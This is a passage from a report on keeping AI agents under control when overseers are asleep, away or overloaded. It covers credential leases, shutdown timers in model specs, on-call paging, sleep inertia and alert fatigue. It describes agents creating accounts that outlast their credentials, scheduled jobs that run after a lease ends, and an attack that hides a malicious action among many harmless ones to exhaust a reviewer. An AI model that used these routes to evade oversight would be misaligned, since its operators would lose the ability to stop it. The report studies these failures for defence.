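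**Copied and newly created credentials** are harder to deal with. A copy of an expiring credential stops working when the original expires, but an agent that reads a permanent password can use it for as long as the password works. The agent may also create its own accounts, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and these remain after its original credentials expire. An agent shouldn't be able to create an account that outlasts its lease, and the company should replace any permanent password the agent could have read.

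Forgotten accounts need a different rule. *Operations & Failure*, part of a guide to running an AI assistant securely, treats inactivity as revocation, so an account the assistant stops using eventually disappears even if nobody remembers to delete it. The waiting period has to be long enough that a temporary outage doesn't remove accounts that are still needed. The rule is sensible, but it can't stop a misbehaving agent, because such an agent is using its accounts.

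A scheduled job can run after the agent's lease has ended. If the database agent schedules a deletion for 6 a.m. and its lease ends at 2 a.m., the scheduler may still carry out the deletion under a system account. Each scheduled job should be tied to the lease under which the agent created it, and the scheduler should check that the lease is still active before running the job.

A lease can also run out in the middle of a task, when the database agent has moved only some of a customer's records. To avoid this, the operator can let the lease expire in two steps. At 2:00 the gateway blocks new tasks but gives the agent ten minutes to finish or undo the current one, and at 2:10 it cuts the agent off completely. The longest possible unsupervised run includes those ten minutes.

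### Drones that lose contact with their pilots

Drone designers have had to decide what an aircraft should do when it loses contact with its overseer, because a radio link can fail at any moment and an aircraft can't safely switch itself off in the air. Many consumer drones let the owner choose in advance whether the aircraft will hover, land or return to its takeoff point. None of these options is always safe. A hovering drone eventually runs out of battery, a landing drone may come down on a road or in a lake, and one that flies straight home may hit a building.

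The same is true of an AI agent. Holding its position is safe for an agent that writes reports but not for one that is halfway through a payment. Finishing the current task is safe if the task is short and nobody suspects a fault. Undoing the work is safe if nobody else has changed the data since. For the hospital's agent, the equivalent of flying home is to hand its work to the laboratory staff, who have to know that this might happen. Operators of larger drones similarly plan the lost-link route before the flight so that air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft clear of it.

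These plans sometimes fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost contact with its operators in Maryland and flew into restricted airspace near Washington. A software fault had kept it from following its programmed route back to base. The operators regained control and landed it safely. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan and sent a crewed aircraft to shoot it down before it left the country's airspace.

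In both cases, people needed a way to intervene that would work even if the drone didn't follow its instructions. An operator that tells its agent to shut down cleanly when the lease ends should also have the gateway cut off the agent's access a few minutes later, in case the agent hasn't shut down.

### What developers tell their models to do

Some developers include rules for when overseers are absent in the documents they use to train their models. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a rule in September 2025 that an agent must act within a "scope of autonomy", an agreement with the user about what it may do and at what cost. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires every such scope to include a "shutdown timer". When the time is up, the model must stop acting until someone confirms a new scope.

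The scope also covers acceptable side effects and when the model has to pause for approval. OpenAI suggests recording it in structured fields for the permitted tools, cut-off time and maximum cost, so that software could enforce it. In one example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London, and the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before booking anything. The model must also make sure that any sub-agents keep to the same scope and stop work when asked. OpenAI warns against scopes so narrow that users confirm everything out of habit.

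This rule is close to a lease, and neither users nor the companies building on OpenAI's models could override it. Its weakness is that it relies on the model to police itself, and OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its models did not yet fully follow the spec.

OpenAI's latest Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, puts more emphasis on obeying people who intervene. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports a new rule, also at the highest level, that models must cooperate with authorized people who want to monitor, correct, replace or stop them, and must follow orders to pause or abandon a task. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes this section and notes another addition that bars models from getting round restrictions by delegating to others.

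These additions help when a person gives an order, but when everyone is asleep, no one gives the order to stop, so the timer matters more. The 2025 spec required each model to follow the version it was trained on and ignore earlier and later ones, so an operator should check that the timer is in the version that applies to its own model.

OpenAI also lowered its rule on side effects to a level that users can explicitly override, a change that Mowshowitz regretted. Under the 2025 version, a model planning an irreversible step was supposed to prepare for an abrupt shutdown, for example by making a backup or recording how to undo what it had done. An operator that depends on this behaviour should include it in its instructions to the agent.

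Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can set back a long task. It asks Claude to look for ways round the delay, such as putting a question to someone or keeping its choices reversible, and to keep working productively in the meantime. Claude should be most willing to wait just before a destructive action. If it notices that no human knows a process is still running, it may bring the work to an orderly close or try to get someone's attention. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen the model or otherwise taken over from those it properly answers to, it should withdraw its help and become passive.

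Under OpenAI's timer, an agent that hears nothing from its overseer must eventually stop, whereas under Anthropic's guidance it should usually continue with care. Anthropic's approach wastes less work when the overseer is at lunch. It is weaker when the overseer has collapsed, because Claude has to notice that nobody is there, and an agent that receives regular automated messages may not notice. An operator can let Claude judge when to pause and also set a lease outside the model that ends at a fixed time.

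### Chips that need a licence to run

Some researchers propose building expiring permissions into the hardware. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, James Petrie (2024) describes "offline licensing", under which an AI chip stops doing useful work unless it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The regulator signs each licence with a secret cryptographic key, and the chip checks the signature. The chip needs no permanent internet connection, because someone can deliver the licence by other means.

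A chip licence would be much harder to get around than an expired password. An agent that had stolen every credential in the company would still need working chips, and so would an operator that ignored an order to stop. But withholding the licence stops everything running on the chip, so if the database agent and the hospital's agent share one, both stop. A month-long licence could also leave a misbehaving agent running for weeks. Chip licences therefore make more sense as a last resort for a government than as a way for a company to supervise its own agents.

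Chipmakers object that this creates a single point of failure. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. If the licensing office's systems were down for longer than the licences lasted, data centres around the world could shut down at the same time. An attacker who stole the signing key could issue licences to anyone, and one who stopped the regulator from sending licences could shut down hospitals and power companies.

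The designers could reduce this risk by dividing the power to renew. If any three of five independent offices could jointly issue a licence, and each was out of action 5% of the time, independently of the others, renewal would be impossible only about 0.1% of the time. A thief would also need three keys instead of one. Chips could slow down before they stopped, to warn their owners. The political objection would remain, since a foreign customer may not want to depend on offices that another government can pressure.

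A company that puts all its agents on leases creates a smaller version of the same problem. If the renewal system fails at 2 a.m., agents that are working perfectly will stop as their leases expire. The company can stagger the end times so that the agents don't all stop at once, and keep a second way to renew leases that uses a different network. The hospital needs a warning early enough for someone to act on it. If its agent's lease ends at 6 a.m., the renewal system should alert the duty manager at 5, then the on-call manager at 5:15 if nobody has renewed it, so that the laboratory still has time to call in extra staff.

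## Reaching the person on call, at night and at weekends

An alert about an expiring lease or a runaway agent is useful at night only if it wakes someone who can act on it. Software companies arrange this by putting an engineer on call for a set period, often a week, to respond to problems at any hour.

### How a page reaches a person

When monitoring software detects a problem, it sends the engineer on call an urgent alert, called a page, which they must acknowledge, usually by pressing a button. If they don't acknowledge it within a set time, the software escalates the page, or passes it to the next person.

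Google has described its practice in two books on site reliability engineering, its name for the work of keeping services running. According to *Being On-Call*, a chapter of the first book, many teams have a primary responder and a secondary, who may receive the pages the primary misses. Two related teams can act as each other's secondary, so neither needs a separate rota for secondaries. Pages can go to several devices, by email, text message, automated phone call and app.

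Google typically gives on-call engineers 5 minutes to respond for urgent services and 30 minutes for others. By then they should be able to work on the system, so acknowledging the alert isn't enough. The times depend on how much disruption the company can tolerate. A service that must work 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter, so a 30-minute response would be too slow. An operator of AI agents can use the harm window to set response times in the same way.

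Google's *On-Call*, from the second book, gives examples of what each response time demands of the engineer.

| Response time | Example | Demands on the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | A network outage that is costing revenue | Stay within arm's reach of a charged, logged-in laptop with network access; don't travel; coordinate with the secondary at all times |
| 30 minutes | A stuck system for processing customer orders | May run a quick errand or make a short commute without cover |
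| Working hours | Failing backups for a service that hasn't launched | None outside working hours |

These are targets, and good public data on how quickly people actually acknowledge pages at night seems to be scarce. An operator's best evidence is probably its own paging records. It should look at nights and weekends separately, because quick answers on weekday afternoons can hide slow ones on Sunday mornings.

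A serious incident also needs an incident commander, who coordinates the people responding. At Evernote, a note-taking company that Google uses as an example, the engineer on call has fixed criteria for identifying the most serious incidents. If an incident meets them, the company pages an incident manager, and the team chooses one person to keep notes and another to handle communications. If the incident involves an AI agent, the commander can look for helper agents and stray accounts while someone else informs customers. The first responder shouldn't wait for the commander before stopping the agent.

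### How many people a rota needs

Google lets its reliability engineers spend at most 25% of their time on call. With a primary and a secondary always on duty, a team at a single site therefore needs at least eight engineers, each on call for one week in four. Google also sets a limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift, because an average incident takes six hours of work, including the analysis and repairs afterwards. A company with 200 agents would reach that limit if each agent caused one real incident every 50 days, which would mean four incidents a day, or two per shift.

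A company with offices in distant time zones can use a "follow the sun" rota, in which each office covers its own daytime. Google has had reliability teams in California and Zürich, which are usually nine hours apart. Two such teams could work from 9:30 a.m. to 9:30 p.m. in California and from 6:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. in Zürich, so nobody would be on duty in the middle of their night. Google recommends at least six engineers at each of two sites and warns that coordinating the sites takes effort.

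This kind of rota helps much less at weekends, because both places have the same days off, but the responder is still more likely to be awake. An alert at five on a Sunday morning in California, like the one OpenAI received on 19 July, would reach someone in Zürich at two in the afternoon, though they might not be near a laptop.

A company with three engineers can't follow Google's rules. If two were always on call, each would be on duty two weeks in every three, and they would probably start missing pages or leave. The company could ask its developers to join the rota or share a secondary on-call engineer with another team. It may be easier to take away the agents' dangerous permissions overnight, so that nothing they do needs a human response before morning.

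### The chance that nobody answers

Suppose a company has three responders, and each answers 90% of pages within five minutes. If their absences are independent, the chance that all three miss a page is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so the company reaches someone 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose there is also a 2% chance of something that makes all three unreachable at once, such as a public holiday or a failed messaging service. The company then reaches someone 0.98 × 99.9% of the time, or about 98%. With a five-minute time-out for each person, 1,000 pages would turn out roughly like this:

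| Responder | Paged after | Latest answer | Pages answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 minutes | 5 minutes | 882 |
| Second | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 88 |
| Third | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 9 |
| Nobody | – | – | 21 |

The shared cause accounts for 20 of the 21 unanswered pages, and halving it would save about ten of them.

Responders can all miss a page for the same mundane reason. On a Google podcast, an engineer recalled being on call for the network that connects the company's internal systems to the internet. He had three minutes to get to a computer after a page, but his team had just moved into a building with terrible phone coverage and Wi-Fi. A backup in the same building would have had the same problem. The company can put its responders on different phone networks, send each page through two messaging services, and check the rota against the holiday calendar. It should also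 make sure that paging doesn't depend on anything the agent can break. If the paging app uses the company's login system and the agent has locked everybody out of it, the page may not reach any of the three responders.

The time-outs use up much of the harm window. In the overnight database job, detection and notification take six of the 30 minutes. If only the third responder answers, after another 15 minutes, nine minutes remain to decide on the stop and carry it out. If carrying it out takes five minutes, as in the earlier calculation, someone who has just woken up has four minutes to decide.

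The company could page all three people at once. The chance of reaching someone would be the same, but the company would know within five minutes whether it had, which saves ten minutes of the harm window. But every alert would wake three people, instead of just over one on average, and each might assume that another was dealing with it. A reasonable compromise is to page everyone at once only when an agent may be doing something irreversible, and to tell each of them to order the stop without checking whether somebody else has.

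Responders can acknowledge a page and then fall asleep again. McFarlane, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Alarm Tones, Voice Warnings, and Musical Treatments*, quote a firefighter who once pressed the button on the pager and "went straight back to sleep again". The paging software therefore needs a second time-out, which starts when the responder acknowledges the page and stops when they record a decision.

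### The first minutes after waking

People think badly just after they wake up, an effect researchers call sleep inertia. Danielle Pisani and Dorothy Bruck, psychologists at Victoria University in Australia, measured how it affects decisions. The Fire Code Reform Centre's *The Effects of Sleep Inertia on Decision-Making Performance* (1997) describes how they used a fire alarm to wake 12 people aged 18 to 30 twice in one night, once from deep sleep and once from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. Each time, the volunteers played a computer game in which they sent a truck and a helicopter to fight spreading forest fires. The researchers counted only what the players saved beyond what would have survived if they had done nothing.

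| Time after waking | Score after deep sleep, as a share of normal | Score after REM sleep, as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 minutes | 51% | 65% |
| 3–6 minutes | 75% | 83% |
| 6–9 minutes | 68% | 97% |
| 9–12 minutes | 74% | 75% |

After 12 to 15 minutes, both groups of scores were close to normal. The recovery was uneven, as expected with only 12 people. The conditions were mild, since the volunteers had practised the game, knew an alarm would wake them, and had nothing at stake.

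In a study at the University of Colorado at Boulder, nine healthy people who had slept eight hours a night added pairs of two-digit numbers after waking. One minute after they woke, their scores were 65% of their best, according to Neuroscience in the News' *Sleep "Fog"*. CU-Boulder's *Grogginess, Disorientation On Awakening More Debilitating Than Sleep Deprivation* reports that the worst effects generally passed within ten minutes, though milder ones often lasted up to two hours. For a short time after waking, the volunteers did worse than after more than 24 hours without sleep.

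Both experiments were small, but a larger body of research has produced similar results. Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues (2023), in *Duration of sleep inertia*, reviewed 70 studies for the European Union's aviation regulator, which wanted to know how soon a resting pilot could take over. Of the 45 that measured duration, 36 found that the impairment had gone within 35 minutes of waking. Almost all the studies took place in laboratories, and only two of the 70 examined decision-making.

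One of those two was a worst case, in which researchers woke ten junior officers at 3 a.m., after less than three hours' sleep, and gave them 15 minutes to plan a response to a simulated attack. Eight failed, compared with three of the ten who had slept until 7:30. The experiment can't separate the effects of grogginess, lack of sleep and the early hour, but an engineer called at 3:10 a.m. may face all three. According to *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings*, impairment on waking tends to be worst when someone wakes from deep sleep, after losing sleep, or between about 3 and 5 a.m. if they normally sleep from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m.

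Being woken at night does not impair every kind of thinking. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* tested whether people who had just woken at night would stick more closely to the first number they saw when making an estimate, a common error known as anchoring, and found that they did not. Fischer and colleagues also found that speed usually suffered at least as much as accuracy, so a groggy responder may reach the right answer if they have time.

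People are poor judges of how alert they are. In 23 of the 30 studies that compared how sleepy people felt with how well they performed, the two did not match. Telling the person on call to wait until they feel alert is therefore of little use.

Driving-simulator experiments in the same review show that newly woken drivers can manage a simple action but struggle with a demanding one. The drivers had slept for 15 to 20 minutes while the car drove itself. When an alert woke them, all took back control within the 15 seconds allowed, but they steered badly for the next three to five minutes. They drifted in their lane by as much as 25 centimetres, compared with 5 centimetres for drivers over many countries' drink-drive limit in another study using the same simulator.

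Countermeasures help, but they take time. Soldiers who chewed caffeine gum on waking needed six to 12 minutes to benefit. In *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia* (2026), Beauchamps, Sauvet and colleagues had some of their 42 volunteers do five minutes of breathing exercises, stretches and squats as soon as they woke. In the first 20 minutes, these volunteers reacted 49 milliseconds faster than a control group and had fewer lapses of attention. The study was exploratory, and reacting quickly to a light differs from judging an agent's logs. A responder who wants to try the exercises should stop the agent first.

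### Writing the first decision in advance

The first decision after waking should resemble taking the wheel, without the steering that follows. It should be simple, reversible and written in advance. For the database agent, the page could read:

> The database agent has deleted more than 500 records in ten minutes. Press STOP to revoke its credentials. If this is a false alarm, stopping the agent means we lose one night's cleanup. After pressing STOP, call the second responder. Do not restart the agent or restore any data yet.

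The responder doesn't have to work out the cause or weigh the consequences, because people who were fully awake have already done so. Revoking the agent's credentials is easy to reverse, but restoring an old copy of the data isn't, so that decision can wait until the responder has been awake for half an hour or a rested colleague takes over.

Such an instruction is harder to write when a needless stop could hurt someone. The hospital's on-call manager could order a full stop within minutes of waking only because the laboratory was ready to phone in urgent results. Without that fallback, she would have had to weigh the danger of stopping the system against the danger of leaving it running while she was half asleep. An operator with no such fallback should pay for someone to be awake all night.

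Google also warns that an engineer under stress who has already seen three pages with the same harmless cause that week will be tempted to assume that the fourth has it too. If an agent can do irreversible damage, the instruction should therefore require the engineer to stop it whenever it crosses the limit, even if the last three alerts were false.

### Why an answered page can still fail

A page that reads "Anomaly detected, severity high" may wake the right person but leave them with no idea what to do. Google's teams usually write a playbook entry for every alert, which explains how serious the alert is and suggests ways to limit the damage. *DrP* (2025), a paper on an investigation platform at Meta, describes attaching the results of automated checks to the alert itself. In scenarios chosen by the platform's developers, this cut the number of steps an engineer needed by a factor of 4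 to 20. The developers counted steps, not minutes, but fewer steps should help most when the engineer has just woken up.

The page can also go to the wrong team. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that 90.7% of the incidents first detected by monitoring software went to the right team at the first attempt. Of those detected by people, 14.3% had to be moved to another team. At night, a misdirected page can wake the wrong person before the right one. Misdirected pages are likely when one team runs an AI agent and another owns the database it is damaging. Both teams should be able to stop the agent, so that whichever one is paged can act.

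Sometimes the right person answers but lacks the access rights to act. Google describes a hypothetical team whose pages often came from congestion on a network it didn't control, so it could only escalate to the team that did. An engineer who can read the agent's logs but can't revoke its credentials is in the same position. The rota should include only people who can stop the agent, and each should check that their login works at the start of their shift. If the stop control works only from the office network, someone at home can't use it.

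The hardest person to replace is the specialist who built the agent. If the agent has 12 credentials and only she knows which ones matter, she is in effect on call every night, and the company has nobody to turn to when she is on a plane. Google expects most new reliability engineers to need three to nine months before they are ready for on-call duty, so the company can't train a substitute in a week. It can instead ask her to build a single control that any engineer can use to revoke all 12 credentials. The engineers will still need her to find the cause and advise on a restart, but by then the agent will no longer be doing damage.

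### AI agents that answer first

Some companies now let an AI agent respond to an alert before waking anyone. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes such agents helping smaller teams find the causes of incidents. Most of its figures come from companies that sell the agents.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an incident from the team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. At 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, an alarm went off for stalling model responses. The AI agent posted a diagnosis and a recommended action 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the engineer on call made the decision. Across the agent's work, 96.9% of its tool calls only read information.

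Other agents do more. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cognition's agent handles thousands of alerts a day, and that at one customer, AngelList, it dealt with half of all incidents from start to finish. Honeycomb (2026), another vendor, promises agents that act only within limits set by the customer's team.

People who run these systems disagree about how much on-call work to hand over to AI. DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026) interviews Nawaz Dhandala, the founder of OneUptime, who would give an AI agent the pager today but wouldn't have six months earlier. In his set-up, the agent investigates while the engineer sleeps, writes a repair, and then pages the engineer to approve it. One of the hosts, Darin Pope, didn't think he could do that. In Salter (2026), *My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool*, the incident specialist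 Beth Adele Long argues for giving AI read-only access during an incident, because any power to make changes strong enough to be useful is probably also dangerous. Palcuie (2026), *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk by a reliability engineer at Anthropic, praises AI's ability to search logs but finds that it still confuses correlation with cause.

Long's caution makes sense for repairs but is too strict for stops. The database agent could delete about 27,000 records in the 13 and a half minutes another agent takes to work out why. An AI responder should be able to pause the database agent at once and investigate afterwards. Under Dhandala's arrangement, the engineer also has to review new code in the first minutes after waking, when they are least fit to do it. If the agent is safely stopped, the review can wait until morning. If it can't wait, the company should page the engineer when the investigation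 begins, so that they have a quarter of an hour to wake up before the diagnosis is ready.

The AI responder also needs oversight. If it wrongly dismisses an alert, no person will hear about the problem that night. It may also fail at the same time as the agents it watches if they share a model or cloud provider. The company can give the responder separate credentials and bar it from closing alerts about itself or about irreversible damage. A timer outside the responder's control can page a person if the responder hasn't finished handling an alert within five minutes, and each morning an engineer can read the alerts it closed.

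Engineers who rarely get paged may also lose the skills they need when the AI responder fails. Google wants each engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who lose touch with a system become overconfident or underconfident. They also discover what they don't know only during an incident. If an AI responder handles nearly every incident, a company may have a full rota of engineers who haven't stopped an agent in a year.

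## Too many alerts: overseers who are present but overloaded

An overseer who is at their desk can still be too late to stop an agent because the alert about it is one of dozens. Suppose each alert takes five minutes to check and 20 arrive every hour. The overseer can check 12 of them, so the backlog grows by eight an hour. After three hours, 24 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait two hours for its turn. If the new alert is about the agent that is deleting customer records, that agent's 30-minute harm window will close before the overseer gets to the alert.

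Few people let a backlog of alerts keep growing. They skim, or they start to dismiss any alert that resembles earlier false ones. This decline in response as alerts multiply, especially false ones, is called alert fatigue. It can be harder to detect than an overseer's absence. If nobody answers a page, the paging software calls the next person, but if a tired overseer clicks "dismiss", the software closes the alert and nobody else hears about it.

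### A hundred false alerts for every true one

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when danger is rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, one of which is dangerous. Its monitor catches the dangerous session but also flags 1% of the harmless ones.

false alerts = 9,999 × 1% ≈ 100

share of alerts that are true = 1 ÷ 101 ≈ 1%

The monitor correctly clears 99% of harmless sessions, yet 99% of its alerts are false. Checking 101 alerts at five minutes each takes one person nearly eight and a half hours, more than a day's work. An overseer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time, so experience teaches overseers to ignore alerts even though some are real.

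The company can reduce the false alerts by making the monitor less likely to flag harmless sessions. If it flagged 0.1% of them, there would be ten false alerts a day. Or the company could have another AI model reread the flagged sessions before a person sees them. If that model cleared 90% of the false alerts but also 5% of the true ones, the overseer would again have ten false alerts a day, but would never see the dangerous sessions the model had cleared.

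### Drug warnings that doctors override

Hospitals have studied alert fatigue for decades. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn of an allergy or a bad interaction with another drug, and the doctor can accept or override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 observational studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) counted 101,492 drug-allergy alerts at a large Alabama hospital in 2023. Staff overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those that warned of potentially life-threatening reactions.

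The doctors may have had good reason for many of these overrides. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. At the Alabama hospital, only 9.7% of alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, while the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had taken the drug before. The override rate barely changed when the possible reaction was deadly, which is more worrying because it suggests that many doctors had stopped distinguishing between alerts.

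Doctors at the hospital had to choose a reason for each override. Some told Masud and colleagues informally that they anticipated the false alerts and picked a meaningless reason, such as the software's default. An operator that requires overseers to write down why an agent should continue could also get meaningless reasons, especially if overseers can pick them from a menu.

Doctors might ignore alerts because they have too many to sort through, or because they pay less attention to an alert the more often they see it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary-care centres in and around New York, who received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, between January 2010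 and June 2013.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients they saw made no difference. New reminders generally did not lose their effect over time. Of the six the researchers could follow, only one showed an early peak and then a decline, a reminder for flu vaccinations, which are seasonal.

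If the 30% drop held for a single clinician, extra reminders could reduce the number that clinician accepted. Someone who accepted 25% of reminders when there were three per visit would accept 17.5% of four and about 12% of five. Going from three reminders to five would lower the number accepted from 0.75 per visit to 0.61.

An observational study is weak support for that calculation. Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, and those with the most complicated patients may have had good reasons to decline more reminders. An earlier review that they cite found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. The finding about repeats is still easy to act on. A monitor that has already reported an agent for reading too many files needn't report it again unless something has changed.

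Alerts can also work. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, eight of 13 randomised trials found that alerts improved doctors' prescribing. Only three of the 13 reported whether patients did better, and two of those found a benefit.

### Alarms in intensive care

Intensive-care monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heartbeat, breathing or blood pressure looks wrong. In 2010 a patient at an American hospital died after several alarms for a low heart rate, and none of the staff on the unit remembered hearing them. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports how many alarms nurses faced in five San Francisco intensive-care units. The researchers recorded every alarm over 31 days, during which the units treated 461 patients.

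The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes. Four specially trained nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms that had signaled one of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false.

Many of the true alarms didn't call for treatment either. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device corrected it each time. Only 12 of these episodes lasted the 30 seconds that would normally justify treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

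A few patients accounted for a large share of the alarms. One produced 45% of the alarms that the nurse scientists examined, because the monitor had trouble reading that patient's heart signal, which was weak in most leads. Another patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. That patient's heart usually beat 130 to 135 times a minute and the alarm limit was 130, so a nurse could have prevented thousands of alarms by raising the limit.

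Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure nurses' responses. A smaller study, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. It measured how long they took to respond to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room. On the general ward, only 1% of the alarms for patients' conditions needed action. Nurses there took an estimated 7.7 minutes to respond if the same patient had set off fewer than 30 needless alarms in the previous two hours, and 15.6 minutes if there had been 80 or more. In intensive care, the time rose from 2.8 to 8.5 minutes.

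The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were, so the needless alarms may not have caused all of the delay. It took place only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The nurses also knew they were on camera, and four of them said being filmed had made them respond faster.

### Control rooms and security teams

On 24 July 1994 a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Over the next few hours, operators pumped liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had stuck shut, although their screens showed it open. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds. The refinery had given about 87% of its alarms high priority, so the priorities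 hardly helped the operators decide which to answer first.

The stuck valve and the misleading screens came first, so having too many alarms did not alone cause the explosion. But the operators had hours to work out what was wrong, and the alarms made that harder.

In 1999 EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial plants, published limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. During normal operation, an average of one every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. After something goes wrong, an operator should get no more than ten in the first ten minutes. These are engineering guidelines based on experience, so the exact numbers shouldn't carry too much weight.

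The company with 10,000 agent sessions would meet that standard, since a hundred alerts over 24 hours is about one every 14 minutes. But an industrial alarm is supposed to call for a known response, such as closing a valve, whereas an alert about an agent often starts an investigation. An operator of AI agents should therefore set its limit by how long people need to check an alert as well as by the number of alerts. The average alert rate can also hide a surge, as it would have at Milford Haven.

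Analysts in security operations centres, who watch a company's computers for break-ins, do work closer to that of an agent's overseer. In 2023 Vectra AI surveyed 2,000 of these analysts, who reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day per team and said they couldn't deal with 67% of them. The figures are the analysts' own estimates, and Vectra profits from the problem because it sells threat-detection software.

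Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). Participants said that most alarms were false, but that many of these were "benign triggers", in which the software had correctly spotted unusual activity with an innocent explanation. Better detection can't remove these, because only someone who knows the business can tell that, say, an administrator is copying files for a legitimate reason. OpenAI's on-call staff may have taken the alert of 27 June for a benign trigger.

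### People who approve what an agent does

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. As with the drug warnings, a high rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading, because most requests are for harmless actions, but people who approve this many get little practice at refusing.

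Many users stop answering approval requests. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is a sensible use of attention while the user is at the keyboard, but nobody is there to step in after the user leaves.

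Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when the person approving an agent's actions gets tired. An AI-assisted guard gave each of 125 actions by a coding agent a risk score, let the low-scoring ones go ahead and sent the others to a simulated reviewer. The chance that the reviewer caught a dangerous action depended on how many they had already reviewed:

chance of catching it = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never more than 1 or less than 0.2

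A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. The guard therefore has to send enough actions for review that it doesn't let dangerous ones through itself, but not so many that the overloaded reviewer starts approving them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
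|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions, because it took that many for the number reaching the reviewer, about 26, to exceed the reviewer's capacity. With 250 harmless actions, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy.

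No people took part in this experiment. Turan acknowledges that the main result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real reviewers. The model's reviewers also never recover, whereas real reviewers can take breaks.

The percentages in the table would be poor targets for a company, because 83 of the 125 actions in the test set needed approval or blocking. If only one session in 10,000 is dangerous, a guard that sent 64% of sessions for review would overwhelm its overseer. Any reviewer still has a limit, beyond which each extra request takes attention away from the others.

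Hospital research only partly supports the model. Nurses who had just heard many needless alarms responded more slowly, as the model predicts. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so the amount of work may matter less than how much of it is repetitive or useless.

It is also unclear what a perfect reviewer would have caught. Turan had an AI model judge the 125 actions in three roles with different attitudes to risk, and its judgments agreed only moderately across roles. In the pragmatic role it rated 87 actions safe, and in the cautious role only 45. At a company with two overseers, whether an action is approved could depend on who is on duty, unless the company has written down which actions they must refuse.

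### Waymo's remote staff in the San Francisco blackout

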